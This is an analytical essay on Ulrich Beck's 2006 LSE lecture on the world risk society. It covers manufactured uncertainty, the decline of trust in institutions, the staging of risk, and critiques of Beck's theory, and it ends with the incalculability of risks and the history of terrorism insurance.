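# Ulrich Beck's 2006 lecture "Living in the World Risk Society"

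## The lecture and the theory behind it

"Living in the World Risk Society" is a lecture that the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) gave at the London School of Economics (LSE) on 15 February 2006. The journal *Economy and Society* published it that August. Beck (2006) argues that modern societies live in expectation of global catastrophes of their own making, and he calls a world shaped by that expectation a "world risk society". He also argues that the most serious of these dangers cannot be calculated or compensated for, and that fear of them can push people and states to cooperate across borders.

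Beck started out in law and switched to sociology at Munich. He held chairs at Münster and Bamberg before returning to Munich as professor in 1992. According to LMU Munich's *Personal Data*, he directed a research centre there on "Reflexive Modernization" from 1999 to 2009. In the lecture, he tells his London audience that he is drawing on the centre's findings. Craig Calhoun, then LSE's director, recalled in a January 2015 tribute that the school had recruited Beck in 1997 as one of its first Centennial Professors.

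The Hobhouse Memorial Public Lecture commemorates L. T. Hobhouse (1864–1929), a liberal political theorist and journalist who in 1907 became one of Britain's first two professors of sociology. In *Equality, sexual values and permissive legislation*, an earlier speaker in the series described Hobhouse's fundamental thesis as the claim that humanity had for the first time reached the stage of self-direction. Beck does not discuss Hobhouse, but his message is close to the opposite. He argues that the societies that direct themselves most thoroughly, through science and planning, produce dangers they can neither foresee nor control.

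### What *Risk Society* had argued

To follow the lecture, a listener in 2006 needed some familiarity with *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), translated as *Risk Society*, the book that had made Beck famous. *Beck to the Future* (Braun and Kluzik 2026) recounts that Beck wrote it without knowing of Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded five months before the book came out. The timing made him seem prophetic. The book sold about 60,000 copies in five years, a figure very few works of post-war social science have reached.

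The theory starts from a change in what societies argue about. Beck (1986) argues that theories of industrial or class society addressed how a society could distribute its wealth unequally and still be seen as legitimate. That question now overlaps with the question of how to prevent, minimize, dramatize or channel the hazards that modernization itself produces. In the preface to the English edition, *Risk Society*, Beck (1992) calls this "a break within modernity" and compares himself to an observer in the early nineteenth century trying to make out industrial society behind the façade of a fading feudal one. He also admits that he is theorizing "without any methodological safeguards". This matters for the lecture because it uses the same theory and method.

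Beck later called the two sides of the break first and second modernity. First modernity is the era of the industrial nation-state, when people trusted that dangers could be controlled. They still expected accidents, but could live with them because accidents could be counted and insured against, and the victims paid. Second modernity is the present, in which that trust fails. *Considering Risk*, Burgess, Wardman and Mythen's introduction to a journal issue on Beck, dates the start of the change in his scheme to the 1970s.

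Manufactured uncertainty breaks the trust. This uncertainty comes from human decisions and from science itself rather than from fate or nature. Burgess and colleagues give the example of antibiotic resistance, which developed because doctors and farmers overused a miracle drug. Beck's own example in the lecture is the coolant CFC. In 1974, some forty-five years after its discovery, the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that it destroys the ozone layer. Nobody had thought of the question when CFC was invented, so the inventors had not ignored a warning. Beck calls this not-knowing, which is ignorance that more research may not remove, including ignorance of what one doesn't know.

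(The example has a flaw. In 2006 Beck lets the damage to the ozone layer lead on to climate change, which runs two problems together. CFCs do trap heat, but a thinner ozone layer does its harm chiefly by letting in ultraviolet radiation. When he reused the passage five years later, in *Living in and coping with world risk society* (2011), he had the chain end in cancer instead.)

Reflexive modernization ties these ideas together. It is the process by which the side effects of modernity's successes undermine its own institutions. Beck tells his audience that the cause is "not the crisis, but the victory of modernity". This sets him apart from theorists who expect modern society to founder on its failures. Climate change, for example, results from thriving industry. For the same reason, he rejects the word "post-modern" and speaks of a "more-modern" world. In the article *World at Risk: The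 New Task of Critical Theory*, he says that the principles of modernity continue but its basic institutions do not.

The word "reflexive" can mislead, because in the lecture's definition nobody has to reflect on anything and side effects do the undermining. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, who introduced the English edition of *Risk Society*, read the term as a learning process in which experts and the public examine the assumptions behind expert claims. Beck's theory needs elements of both readings. Side effects by themselves damage lungs and forests, but an institution loses authority only once people connect the damage with it. Beck partly concedes this when he writes that science, state and military are undermined by a "growing awareness" of their inefficiency. The theory therefore depends on an account of how people come to that awareness.

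### From trustee to suspect

The lecture explains why the public comes to distrust the institutions meant to manage risk. Science, business and politics are supposed to guarantee rationality and security, but their methods don't work on manufactured uncertainties, because there is no series of past cases from which to calculate. The institutions could admit this openly. But politicians have a duty to avert danger, and an omission harms them far more than an overreaction, so they promise a safety they cannot deliver. Beck recalls ministers who jumped into rivers or had their children eat hamburgers to prove that all was well. After that, any doubt or accident looks like a broken promise. The public begins to see the institutions as a source of risk as well as a means of managing it, and they go, in his phrase, "from trustee to suspect".

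The hamburgers allude to BSE, or mad cow disease, the British crisis of the 1990s. The crisis fits the pattern closely. Industrial farming appeared to have produced a disease that science did not understand, and the government tended to deny, wrongly, that people could catch it. Burgess and colleagues write that each assurance about British beef deepened the mistrust.

Lash and Wynne give a smaller example of this mechanism. British farm workers reported that herbicides were making them ill. The government's Pesticides Advisory Committee, mostly toxicologists, consulted the laboratory literature and found no risk. The workers returned with a thicker dossier, which the committee dismissed as anecdote. When pressed a third time, the committee again found no danger, provided that manufacturers made the herbicide, and workers used it, under the correct conditions. But the workers knew that instructions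 got lost, that the right sprayers and protective clothing were often missing, and that the job had to be done whatever the weather. Even if the committee read the literature correctly, its conclusion was of no use to anyone working in the fields.

Yet "from trustee" implies that people once trusted the institutions in charge, which Lash and Wynne doubt. They report that fieldwork often finds people who never thought well of these institutions but kept quiet because they saw no way to influence them. If they are right, the change since the 1970s is at least partly in what people are willing to say aloud. Beck gives no survey of trust over time that could settle the question. Although the lecture mentions Munich research, its printed reference list has a single entry, an essay on precaution by the French philosopher François Ewald. BSE makes the decline in trust believable for one country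 in one decade, but Beck only asserts it for modernity as a whole.

Beck's next argument is more original. When people stop believing the experts, each person is left by default to decide alone what is dangerous. Beck calls this "tragic individualization", and his example is genetically modified food. Regulators and scientists cannot foresee its long-term consequences, so they leave the decision to the "responsible consumer" in the supermarket. Beck considers this appeal to responsibility cynical, a way for institutions to whitewash their own failure. The shopper is in no better position to judge than the regulator, and in most respects a worse one. Even if she knows from the label that the soya is modified, she cannot find out what eating it for thirty years will do by reading the label or by looking at the soya or tasting it. The individualization is tragic because she still depends on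 the same experts she has learned to doubt, whose judgement she, in Beck's words, "cannot, yet must trust".

This idea is a darker version of individualization, which had long been part of Beck's theory. In his account, people shed the norms and hierarchies of class and family and have to shape their own lives. Burgess and colleagues stress the hopeful side, since people freed from old constraints can also challenge the experts and help steer modernization. The lecture's portrayal of the shopper retains little of this hope.

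Beck is convincing about individuals' dependence on experts, but he seems to overstate their isolation. After Chernobyl, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England and stayed there much longer than scientists had predicted. Many sheep farmers suspected that some of it came from the nearby nuclear plant at Sellafield. Scientists said they could tell the two sources apart, and the farmers had no means of checking that claim, which fits Beck's account of dependence. However, Lash and Wynne found that the farmers hesitated to voice their suspicion because sons, daughters and friends worked at the plant. Family and livelihood shaped what the farmers were prepared to believe, so they were not left to judge the risk alone.

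### Irony, and three questions

The lecture begins with the sentence "The narrative of risk is a narrative of irony." Beck uses "irony" to describe efforts that bring about the opposite of what they aimed at, or that are helpless against the thing that matters. Unlike Socrates, who knew that he knew nothing, a scientific society does not know what it does not know, as a result of its own perfection. The United States spent billions on a missile shield, but the attackers of 11 September 2001 used passenger aircraft. States restrict civil liberties to protect a free society, but may end up abolishing it without removing the terrorist threat.

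Irony gives the lecture a tone and a recurring device, but the cases Beck calls ironic don't share a common cause. CFCs harmed people as a side effect of something useful, while the hijackers intended harm and looked for a gap in the defences. Beck himself drops the word for decisions about war and peace made in ignorance, where, he says, "one can no longer talk about irony".

Beck wants the irony because it can also work in reverse. If control can produce danger, danger might produce something good that nobody planned. He calls this a "ruse of history", an idea that comes from Hegel, and it lets him reject both utopianism and pessimism. He says people who feel risk everywhere can react with denial, apathy or transformation, and the lecture is about transformation.

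Beck organizes the lecture around three questions. He first asks what is new about today's risks, and answers that they cross borders and cannot be calculated or compensated for. He also discusses trust in this part. He then asks what good global risks may do, and describes a "cosmopolitan moment", an opening for cooperation across borders, which he divides into six components. Finally, he asks what sociology must change.

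Beck answers that question in less than two of the seventeen printed pages. He criticizes methodological nationalism, the habit in social science of treating the nation-state as the natural unit of study. He compares a state that tackles global risks alone to a drunk who has lost his wallet in the dark and searches under the street lamp because he can see there. He thinks researchers make the same mistake. He singles out the two main schools of risk research, which follow the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the philosopher Michel Foucault. He complains that both set up the problem so that every battle over risk ends by reproducing the existing order, and so they cannot notice when risk weakens a government or a corporation. The lecture contains no worked example of the alternative. Beck criticized methodological nationalism more concretely at an LSE workshop in 2002, whose notes Helmut Anheier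 published below Calhoun's tribute. There Beck pointed out that even "global" research on inequality usually rests on some 200 separate national frames, one for each country.

### Before and after the lecture

Beck reused his own material freely, but only one part of the lecture condenses an existing book. The sixth component of the cosmopolitan moment outlines *Power in the Global Age*, which had just appeared in English and whose argument Beck himself dated to 2002. The lecture was closer to a draft of *World at Risk*, which came out in German in 2007 and in English in 2009. Its ideas were not new in 2006, though. LMU Munich's *Journal articles* (2017), a list of his papers, includes one from 1996 entitled "World Risk Society as Cosmopolitan Society?". The lecture can be called a condensed version of Beck's later theory if that means the thinking of his last two decades; it dates from the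 middle of that period.

A second lecture, *Risk Society's 'Cosmopolitan Moment'* (Beck, 2008), repeats long passages of the 2006 lecture word for word and adds material on the financial crisis. Beck spoke under the same title at Harvard in November 2008, according to a poster from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology & Society.

| Lecture, February 2006 | *World at Risk* (2007; English 2009) | "Cosmopolitan Moment" lecture, 2008 |
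|---|---|---|
| "Old dangers – new risks: what is new about world risk society?" | Chapter 3, first section, under almost the same heading | Part 1, same heading, much of it verbatim |
| The "ruse" of risk and the cosmopolitan moment | Chapter 3, second section, with "cunning of history" for "ruse" | Part 2, expanded, with bankers and bailouts |
| Clash of risk cultures between Europe and the United States | Chapter 4, in the title | Dropped |
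| "Failed states", even in the West | Chapter 4, last section | Kept, with Iceland as the first example |
| "From trustee to suspect" and "Tragic individualization" | No chapter or section title | Dropped |
| Outline of *Power in the Global Age* | Related section on "cosmopolitan political realism" in chapter 11 | Kept, largely verbatim |

By 2011 Beck had changed his examples again. In 2006 he called the Iraq War the "last and most striking example" of conflict over unknown dangers. Five years later he used the same words to introduce the volcanic ash clouds that had grounded European flights in spring 2010. A volcano is an odd example for a theory of manufactured uncertainty, even if grounding the aircraft was a human decision. The sentence works for a war or an ash cloud with little change, which may show how general the theory is, but also suggests that it rules out little.

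### Beck's standing now

Sociologists have long disagreed about Beck's work. According to Burgess and colleagues, critics within the discipline said he lacked evidence and underrated class, but some of this criticism came from lazy reading. Mythen (2018), in *The Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, credits *Risk Society* with changing how people understand the world, but finds that it influenced risk research less than one might expect.

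In September 2026, Braun and Kluzik reread Beck's *Risk Society*, forty years after it appeared, and were startled by how current it seemed. The book covers hazardous substances that threaten health and ecosystems, the erosion of scientific expertise and overburdened parliaments, and it even discusses working from home and a basic income. They count 25 editions and translations into 35 languages. For about two decades, they write, much of German sociology had to engage with its theses. Now most sociology degrees no longer include the book, and even sociologists cannot assume that their colleagues know what it says. One reason Braun and Kluzik offer is that the school around Beck has gone quiet. The Munich research centre closed in 2009, Beck died in 2015, and Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim, his wife and frequent co-author, died in 2025. They find that the remaining members share no recognizable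 programme, though much of their work still draws on the ideas of 1986.

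## Risk as the anticipation of catastrophe

Early in the lecture, Beck raises an obvious objection to his own theory. Europe is much safer than Afghanistan or the war-torn parts of Africa, and modern societies have largely brought accidents, violence and sickness under control, so an outsider might conclude that Europeans are worrying about "luxury risks", encouraged by the mass media. A colleague at a British conference had once told Beck that his thesis had a "German taste" of security and wealth, and that Britain could not afford to be a risk society. The BSE crisis broke out a couple of months later. Beck answers the objection with a definition, "Risk means the anticipation of catastrophe", rather than with evidence that the world has become more dangerous.

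The argument takes him one paragraph, and much of the theory rests on it. It has five steps:

1. A catastrophe is an event, while a risk is the expectation of one. The attack of 11 September 2001 was a catastrophe. The next attack, which people now fear, is a risk.
2. An expectation exists socially only when something makes it present to people, since nobody can see a future attack or flood. Beck lists visualization techniques, symbolic forms and mass media, and says that without them risks "are nothing at all".
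3. Once people expect a disaster, the expectation compels them to act.
4. It does so whether or not the world is objectively safer than it used to be. Beck calls that question "irrelevant", and this is his answer to the objection about luxury risks.
5. When the disaster happens, it stops being a risk, and the risk moves on. After a terrorist attack, people expect further attacks, or wars, or the loss of civil liberties.

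The claim that expecting a disaster compels action is too strong. Beck himself says that people who feel risk everywhere may react with denial or apathy. In *World Risk Society and Ecoglobalism*, a study of risk in literature, Mayer observes that governments and publics around the world mostly accept the danger of climate change but have done too little about it, partly because they fear the cost of strict climate laws. Expecting a disaster puts pressure on a government, but the government can resist if acting is expensive enough.

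Climate change also fits badly with the clean switch from risk to catastrophe. Unlike a bomb, which has either gone off or not, a warming climate harms people now and threatens worse later. Mayer quotes the literary scholar Ursula Heise's remark that, in the risk perspective, "crises are already underway all around". Beck could answer that the damage already done is the catastrophe and the damage to come is the risk. That seems right, but then the two coexist for decades, with no moment when one turns into the other.

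### How "staging" entered the text

Beck later called the work of making a future disaster present to an audience "staging". The 2006 lecture contains the idea but not the word. Its closest phrase is the "world stage", on which risk appears once God has left it. The first chapter of *World at Risk* is called "Staging Global Risk" in the English edition, and a later chapter deals with the staging of violence. When Beck reused the lecture in 2008, he added "without staging" to the sentence about visualization, symbols and media. The two words are missing again from his 2011 version, probably because he went back to the 2006 text to revise it, so the omission is unlikely to mean that he had changed his mind.

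The 2008 lecture also states the underlying idea more forcefully. Beck explains how faith in free markets could collapse within weeks, and warns his audience not to attribute this to the catastrophe itself, which only destroys: "The anticipation of catastrophe does it." The financial crisis is an awkward case for this claim because the governments that rescued banks in 2008 feared a general collapse but were also dealing with losses that had already occurred.

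For Beck, a real danger needs "staging" as much as an invented one, although the theatrical term can suggest fakery. Nobody can see carbon dioxide or feel a rise in the planet's average temperature, so people know about climate change from graphs, computer models and photographs. Drawing on *World at Risk*, Mayer counts the graphs and statistics of scientific modelling as risk scenarios, alongside novels such as Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* (2012). Egner's *Enforced Cosmopolitanization and the Staging of Risks* points to the paradox that scientists, in trying to reduce risks, keep identifying new ones and amplify the public's sense of danger. This does not mean that they made the danger up. Authorities can also stage safety, as the ministers did when they had their children eat hamburgers.

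The event that best illustrates Beck's argument happened after he gave the lecture. In August 2006, the month the lecture was published, American, British and Pakistani authorities thwarted a plot to bomb at least seven American and Canadian airliners after take-off from Heathrow (Hoffman, 2009, *Radicalization and Subversion*). The plotters planned to use liquid explosives. On 6 November, an EU-wide regulation came into force that severely restricted the liquids passengers could take into the cabin.

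Beck discusses the case on the opening pages of *World at Risk*. No aircraft exploded and television had no wreckage to show, yet millions of passengers faced restrictions for the foreseeable future because an attack that had not happened was now on their minds. The rule covered the whole European Union, although the plot concerned flights from only one airport. This is because, as Beck explains in the same chapter, a catastrophe happens at a particular time and place, but the anticipation of one has no such limits, so the next attack could come anywhere.

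The example supports Beck's main point, since the law changed within three months though no catastrophe had occurred. But the expectation of one had a concrete basis, because the police had arrested suspects. Beck gives no evidence for his claim that passengers accepted the rules "without demur".

Another case in the chapter distinguishes more clearly between the expectation of a catastrophe and the catastrophe itself. A small environmental group from Westphalia and its European partners took their protest against a nuclear power station planned at Belene, Bulgaria, to the doors of Deutsche Bank. Deutsche Bank and HypoVereinsbank withdrew their financing, citing a high risk to their reputation. They maintained that the decision had nothing to do with any assessment of the project, environmental or otherwise. If that was true, the banks were reacting only to how the protesters had presented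 the danger.

### Who gets to define a risk

If a risk has to be staged before it counts, it matters who controls the staging. Beck uses the term "relations of definition" for the rules and powers that settle what counts as a risk, who must prove it and who is liable. He models the term on Marx's relations of production, in which some people own the land and machines and others have to work for them. This arrangement determines who profits. In the British herbicide dispute, for example, farm workers had to prove that the chemicals harmed them, and a committee of toxicologists decided what counted as proof.

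Beck says that inequalities of this kind let powerful actors "maximize risks for 'others'" and minimize them for themselves. In 2006 he accused Western governments and powerful companies of defining risks for other people. In 2008 he changed this to "produce and define", a more serious charge because it accuses the same actors of creating the dangers and deciding what counts as dangerous.

Beck's analogy between the power to define risks and the ownership of factories in Marx is useful up to a point. It draws attention to the burden of proof, which often decides a dispute before anyone has looked at the evidence. But the power to define risks seems to change hands more easily than property does. The Belene protesters, with few resources, got two large banks to treat a reactor as a risk, while a demonstration outside a factory doesn't change who owns it. Beck also doesn't identify a class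 that holds this power the way Marx's capitalists hold the factories.

Countries also differ over where the burden of proof should lie. Beck contrasts laissez-faire, which treats a thing as safe until someone proves it dangerous, with precaution, which treats nothing as safe until someone proves it harmless. He places this disagreement within a larger "clash of risk cultures", a phrase adapted from the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had predicted a clash of civilizations rooted in religion. In Beck's version, beliefs about risk take the place of religions. Europeans worry about climate change and perhaps global finance and think Americans are hysterical about terrorism, while Americans worry about terrorism and think Europeans are hysterical about the environment.

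Beck ranks this clash with the religious wars of the pre-modern era and the class conflict of first modernity for three reasons: everyone's survival may be at stake, people have to decide in a state of not-knowing, and they can't proceed by trial and error, because nobody can permit "just a small amount of nuclear energy". These reasons explain why quarrels about risk are bitter, but not why they should divide Europe from the United States.

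The evidence for such a line is thin. Beck shifts from "the US government" to "the Americans" without citing an opinion poll. He also remarks that "Whoever believes in God is a risk atheist", which is hard to reconcile with his picture of a religious America gripped by fear of terrorists. *World at Risk* later gave some counterexamples. The European Union restricted liquids because of terrorism. In January 2007, American companies called on President Bush to support global climate regulation. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the governor of California, and the EU's environment commissioner were both forcing carmakers to cut carbon dioxide emissions sharply. Americans evidently disagreed with one another about climate change, and some of them agreed with the EU. Even so, Beck kept the phrase in the title of a 2011 article, "Clash of Risk Cultures or Critique of American Universalism", which appears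 in the Munich list of his papers, *u.beck journal articles* (2017).

### The quarrel with Douglas and Foucault

The idea that cultures fear different things predates Beck's lecture. Mary Douglas had argued for decades that people blame misfortune on those who break a group's rules, and that this helps hold the group together. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), she and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the idea to American disputes over air pollution and nuclear power. They argued that people committed to equality tend to fear environmental disaster because such fears justify curbs on the commerce that makes people unequal. People who prize individual freedom or established hierarchy play down the same dangers to protect business and those in authority.

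According to *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of this literature, the approach explains what a list of hazards can't: why some dangers turn into disputes over blame and power while people tolerate others. Survey researchers have found the predicted links between worldviews and fears, although critics say worldviews account for only a modest part of the differences in individuals' fears.

Researchers who follow Foucault start from government instead. They treat risk as a technique: officials and insurers collect statistics, sort people by probability and use the categories to steer their behaviour. These researchers ask what such calculation allows the authorities to do, and are less concerned with whether the world has become more dangerous. Aradau and van Munster take this approach in *Governing Terrorism through Risk*. The 11 September attacks seemed to confirm Beck's theory, and led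 them to ask what it means to "govern through risk". They disagree with Beck about the answer.

Beck praises both traditions for showing that risk is a battle over the power of the state and of science, and he considers their results indispensable. But he complains that they see risk only as a support for existing power.

This charge against Douglas is only half fair, because in *Risk and Culture* egalitarians use the fear of disaster to attack commercial and governmental elites. Beck has a better argument against her in *World at Risk*, where he disputes that struggles over blame are the same in all societies. In pre-modern times, people could blame disasters on gods, demons or nature. Today's risks result from decisions, so people can hold someone to account for them, and conflicts over blame extend into the institutions that made the decisions.

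The charge fits the Foucault tradition better, but Beck's most memorable example suits that tradition very well. After the Heathrow plot, governments used an attack that never happened as grounds for regulating what millions of people carry in their hand luggage, and by Beck's own account the passengers went along with it. Belene supports Beck, because there the expectation of a disaster worked against two powerful companies. His disagreement with the Foucauldians is narrower than he makes it sound, since he accepts in the lecture that manufactured uncertainty can "reaffirm state power" and insists only that it can also undermine that power. Mythen and Walklate (2016), in *Not knowing, emancipatory catastrophism and metamorphosis*, report that Foucauldian scholars of security have tended to dismiss Beck's thesis outright or treat it as trivial.

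### Is a risk anything more than a perception?

In *Against Beck*, Campbell and Currie (2006) attack the foundation of Beck's argument. They defend professional risk analysis and argue that Beck misunderstands probability and fails in his attempt to equate risk with the perception of risk.

In *Risk Society*, Beck writes that risks and perceptions of them "are not different things, but one and the same". The risk scientist Terje Aven says in a University of Stavanger podcast (2025) that this makes no sense. He argues that liking or disliking something affects how risky it feels, but doesn't belong in a scientific account of the risk. For instance, extensive data show that commercial flying is safe, even if some passengers perceive it differently. Aven accepts that a risk *assessment* is a social construction, because analysts have to choose assumptions and judge the strength of the evidence,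 but he doesn't think it follows that the risk itself is socially constructed.

Aven also concedes that lay people sometimes judge a risk better than experts do, because experts tend to consider only probabilities and past data and leave out the remaining uncertainty. This is close to what Beck says about the limits of expertise, and Aven's point doesn't require risk and perception to be the same thing.

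*On the critique of Beck's view on risk and risk analysis* (2012), a paper in the journal *Safety Science*, examines Campbell and Currie's assumptions that risk is a function of probability and harm, that it really exists and that people can be wrong about it. Other researchers define risk differently, and some of their definitions make it harder to separate belief from truth. The paper finds the case against Beck "still strong and relevant", but finds more support for his view of belief and truth if he is read generously.

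The generous reading is most plausible for events without a track record. Airline passengers can compare their fears with millions of past flights, but no such record exists for a plot by unknown people using a new method, so it is unclear what its "true" probability would be. Yet people can still underestimate the risk of such a plot, which would be impossible if the risk were whatever they perceived. Hoffman writes that the authorities, pundits and the media at first dismissed the Heathrow plotters as amateurs, whereas he counts the plot among al-Qaeda's most important operations of those years.

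Beck treats two separate claims as one. The first is that perceived risk drives politics. The liquids rule and the Belene withdrawal support this, as does the Iraq War, which Beck says was fought at least partly to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The second claim is that risk is nothing but perception, and the Iraq War is evidence against it. The invaders found no stockpiles of these weapons. The fear was politically powerful but mistaken, and it could be mistaken only if the actual risk differed from the perceived risk.

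The lecture depends on that distinction. Beck warns that the more emphatically people deny that world risk society exists, the more easily it can become a reality. If risks were only perceptions, denying them would get rid of them. CFCs, for example, were damaging the ozone layer before anyone suspected it. When Beck accuses powerful actors of maximizing risks for others, he surely means that they expose people to harm, not merely that they frighten them.

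Mythen and Walklate defend Beck's liking for ambiguity. On their view, risk has replaced class as the main thing that determines how secure people are, and people from lower classes are also more exposed to risk. Those claims are compatible, since a danger can threaten everyone and still harm the poor most. But risk can't both be identical with the perception of it and exist without being perceived, so an appeal to ambiguity doesn't resolve this contradiction.

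Distinguishing "danger" from "risk" would save most of the argument. "Danger" can mean whatever may harm people, noticed or not, and "risk" can mean a danger, real or imagined, that people have come to expect. CFCs were then a danger from the start and became a risk in 1974. On this reading, the statement that unstaged risks are "nothing at all" means only that a danger nobody has heard of has no influence on politics, which is true. However, this reading weakens Beck's answer to the objection about luxury risks. He has shown that fear can change laws and stop power stations even in a safe society, but his critic can accept this and still think the fears are out of proportion. To answer him, Beck has to show that the dangers themselves have changed.

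## Ecological, financial and terrorist risks, and the limits of calculation

Beck argues that the dangers themselves have changed. In the lecture he says that global risks have no fixed location, that nobody can calculate them, and that no payment makes up for the damage. He applies all three claims to climate change, financial crashes and terrorism, although these dangers have rather little in common. The lecture's printed abstract distinguishes ecological and financial dangers, which are side effects, from the "intentional catastrophes" that terrorists cause by exploiting the vulnerability of modern society. The body of the lecture barely returns to this distinction, and Beck explains it better elsewhere.

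### Side effects and intentions

Beck had already distinguished side-effect catastrophes from deliberate ones in "The Terrorist Threat: World Risk Society Revisited" (2002), an article on the attacks of 11 September. Side-effect catastrophes are unwanted results of useful activities, as when a power station burns coal to make electricity and also warms the climate. In his 2008 lecture, Beck calls such dangers "a mixture of goods and bads", useful to some people and destructive to others, whereas the threat of terrorism has no compensating benefit. A government can cap or tax emissions and bargain with the people who gain from them. No number of bombings is treated as acceptable, so the argument about terrorism is over how much money and liberty to give up to prevent it.

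The two kinds of danger also differ in who defines them. Experts disagree in public about chemicals or the climate. In a 2002 passage that Aradau and van Munster quote, Beck argued that with terrorism the power of definition passes from experts to "states and intelligence agencies", and the variety of expert opinion gives way to "the simplification of enemy images". Outside scientists can hardly check intelligence files the way they can check climate models.

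Beck discusses financial risks most fully in a lecture he gave in Seoul in March 2008. A financial crisis does social damage from the start, because it destroys the expectation that debtors will pay, whereas pollution does physical damage first and social damage later. People therefore find a financial crisis easier to blame on one country, as the names "Asian Crisis" and "Russian Crisis" suggest, or to treat as the private misfortune of those who lost their jobs. Beck says the upheaval of the Asian crisis led to violence against scapegoated minorities. He also warned, less than six months before Lehman Brothers failed, that nobody could rule out a worldwide financial disaster on the scale of 1929.

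Beck's division of risks into side effects and intended harms has no separate category for harm that people foresee but don't intend. The inventors of CFCs had no warning of the harm they would cause, but a government that approves a coal-fired power station today knows that its carbon dioxide will do damage. Beck counts both harms as side effects, yet the government is responsible in a way the inventors were not. The difference matters because his theory stresses holding decision-makers to account.

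### No location, no odds, no compensation

The first feature, de-localization, has three forms. Climate change is de-localized in space because it crosses borders. Nuclear waste is de-localized in time because its effects take so long to appear that nobody can set reliable limits on them. Financial crises are Beck's example of social de-localization, in which the chain of causes is so long that nobody can reliably say who did what to whom.

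Each example fits its own form better than the other two. Nuclear waste, for example, is stored at a specific site. Researchers can also estimate how much carbon dioxide each country has emitted, although linking those emissions to a particular flooded house is much harder. Beck describes all global risks as "in principle omnipresent", a phrase that fits climate change well but most other dangers only loosely.

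Beck credits economists with discovering the second feature, incalculability. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in a 1937 article that Beck quotes at length. Keynes's examples include the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, and he concludes, "We simply do not know." Beck's quotation omits Keynes's first example, the prospect of a European war, although it would have suited a lecture on war and terrorism better than the price of copper.

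By Knight's definition, most of what Beck calls risk is uncertainty. *Risk as zombie category*, an article on Beck's treatment of ignorance, argues that his notion of risk no longer applies to the world he describes and has become a "zombie category", his own dismissive term for outdated sociological concepts. A theory of not-knowing would have served him better. The complaint is fair, but Beck had a reason to keep the word "risk", which implies, unlike "ignorance", that somebody made a decision.

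Keynes's examples also show that people can price something without knowing the odds. Investors buy twenty-year bonds, though none of them knows what interest rates will be in twenty years. Insurers may therefore still be able to cover an incalculable danger, at a price that is partly a guess.

Non-compensability, the third feature, separates these risks from the insurable accidents of first modernity. In 2006 Beck named three cases in which it would be "too late" for compensation: irreversible climate change, irreversible interventions in human genetics, and terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. In 2008 he replaced genetics with the collapse of the global financial system. The change made the lecture topical but weakened the list, because money can make up for at least some of the losses in a crash. He had said in Seoul that nobody could compensate the millions whom a crisis leaves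 poor or unemployed, and that it "makes no sense to insure" against a global recession. No private company could provide such insurance, but states run unemployment insurance and guarantee bank deposits, which partly compensate people for this kind of harm.

### Where an insurer's arithmetic fails

An invented example shows what calculation requires. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a fire that does £200,000 of damage. The average loss per house is £200 a year, which is the fair premium before costs and profit. The insurer collects £2 million a year and expects to pay out the same amount for ten fires. Some years are worse, but if the fires are independent, a year with more than twenty comes about once in six centuries, so a modest reserve is enough.

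Now suppose the insurer knows only that the chance of a fire is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The fair premium could be anything from £0.20 to £2,000. If the insurer guesses too low, it may go bankrupt, and if it guesses too high, few people will buy the policy.

Alternatively, the insurer may know the odds exactly, but the houses stand so close together that either all of them burn or none do. The average loss is still £200 per house, but a fire costs £2 billion, or a thousand years of premiums.

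An arsonist causes a different problem because he responds to defences. If the owners on one side of town install alarms, he goes to the other side, so last year's figures are a poor guide to this year's fires.

Beck tends to treat these problems as one. Only the insurer who can't estimate the odds suffers from not-knowing. The insurer facing the £2 billion fire may understand the danger perfectly but have too little money, in which case a government could help. The arsonist comes closest to Beck's account of terrorism. In Seoul, he argues that the concept of an accident no longer applies to it, because terrorists need only aim at "residual risks", the dangers that remain after safety measures are in place. Engineers may reasonably ignore the chance that an airliner will hit a particular tower by accident, but that chance doesn't apply when a hijacker has chosen the tower.

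### What insurers did after 11 September

Insurance offers a way to test the theory. Beck wrote in 1999 that world risk society "balances its way along beyond the limits of insurability". According to Aradau and van Munster, he still maintained in 2002 that no private company would be willing to bear the costs of future catastrophes such as terrorist attacks.

Hemenway (2026) notes in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* that standard commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism before September 2001. Most of the losses from the September 11 attacks fell on reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. The industry lobbied for government help, and an official of the US General Accounting Office told Congress that insurers and reinsurers had decided terrorism was "not an insurable risk at this time". Congress responded with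 the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government and insurers share losses. According to an article published by the Cato Institute (2005), the act provided up to $100 billion in cover for attacks on American soil by foreign interests.

Events up to this point seem to support Beck, but his critics look at what happened next. Aradau and van Munster point out that private companies went on insuring terrorism, and that the act described the government's role as temporary, to last only until a private market had developed. In *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, Ericson and Doyle (2004) report findings that challenge many of Beck's claims about insurability. But they also found that the insurance system is fragile and that, although it protects against uncertainty, it sometimes adds to it. Insurers who face both windfall profits and catastrophic losses can create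 shortages of cover, and their decisions leave some customers out.

Bougen, a management scholar at the University of New Mexico, objects that the debate neglects the legislators who determined these arrangements. This is a useful correction, because whether terrorism counts as insurable depends partly on what a parliament will pay for.

The American market for terrorism insurance still depends on government support that was meant to be temporary. Congress has renewed the programme several times, and by late September 2026 both chambers had approved another seven years but still had to reconcile their different thresholds, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*. An insurer that covers terrorism only with government backing has not really judged the risk to be insurable, even if the programme's defenders can call it a successful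 partnership.

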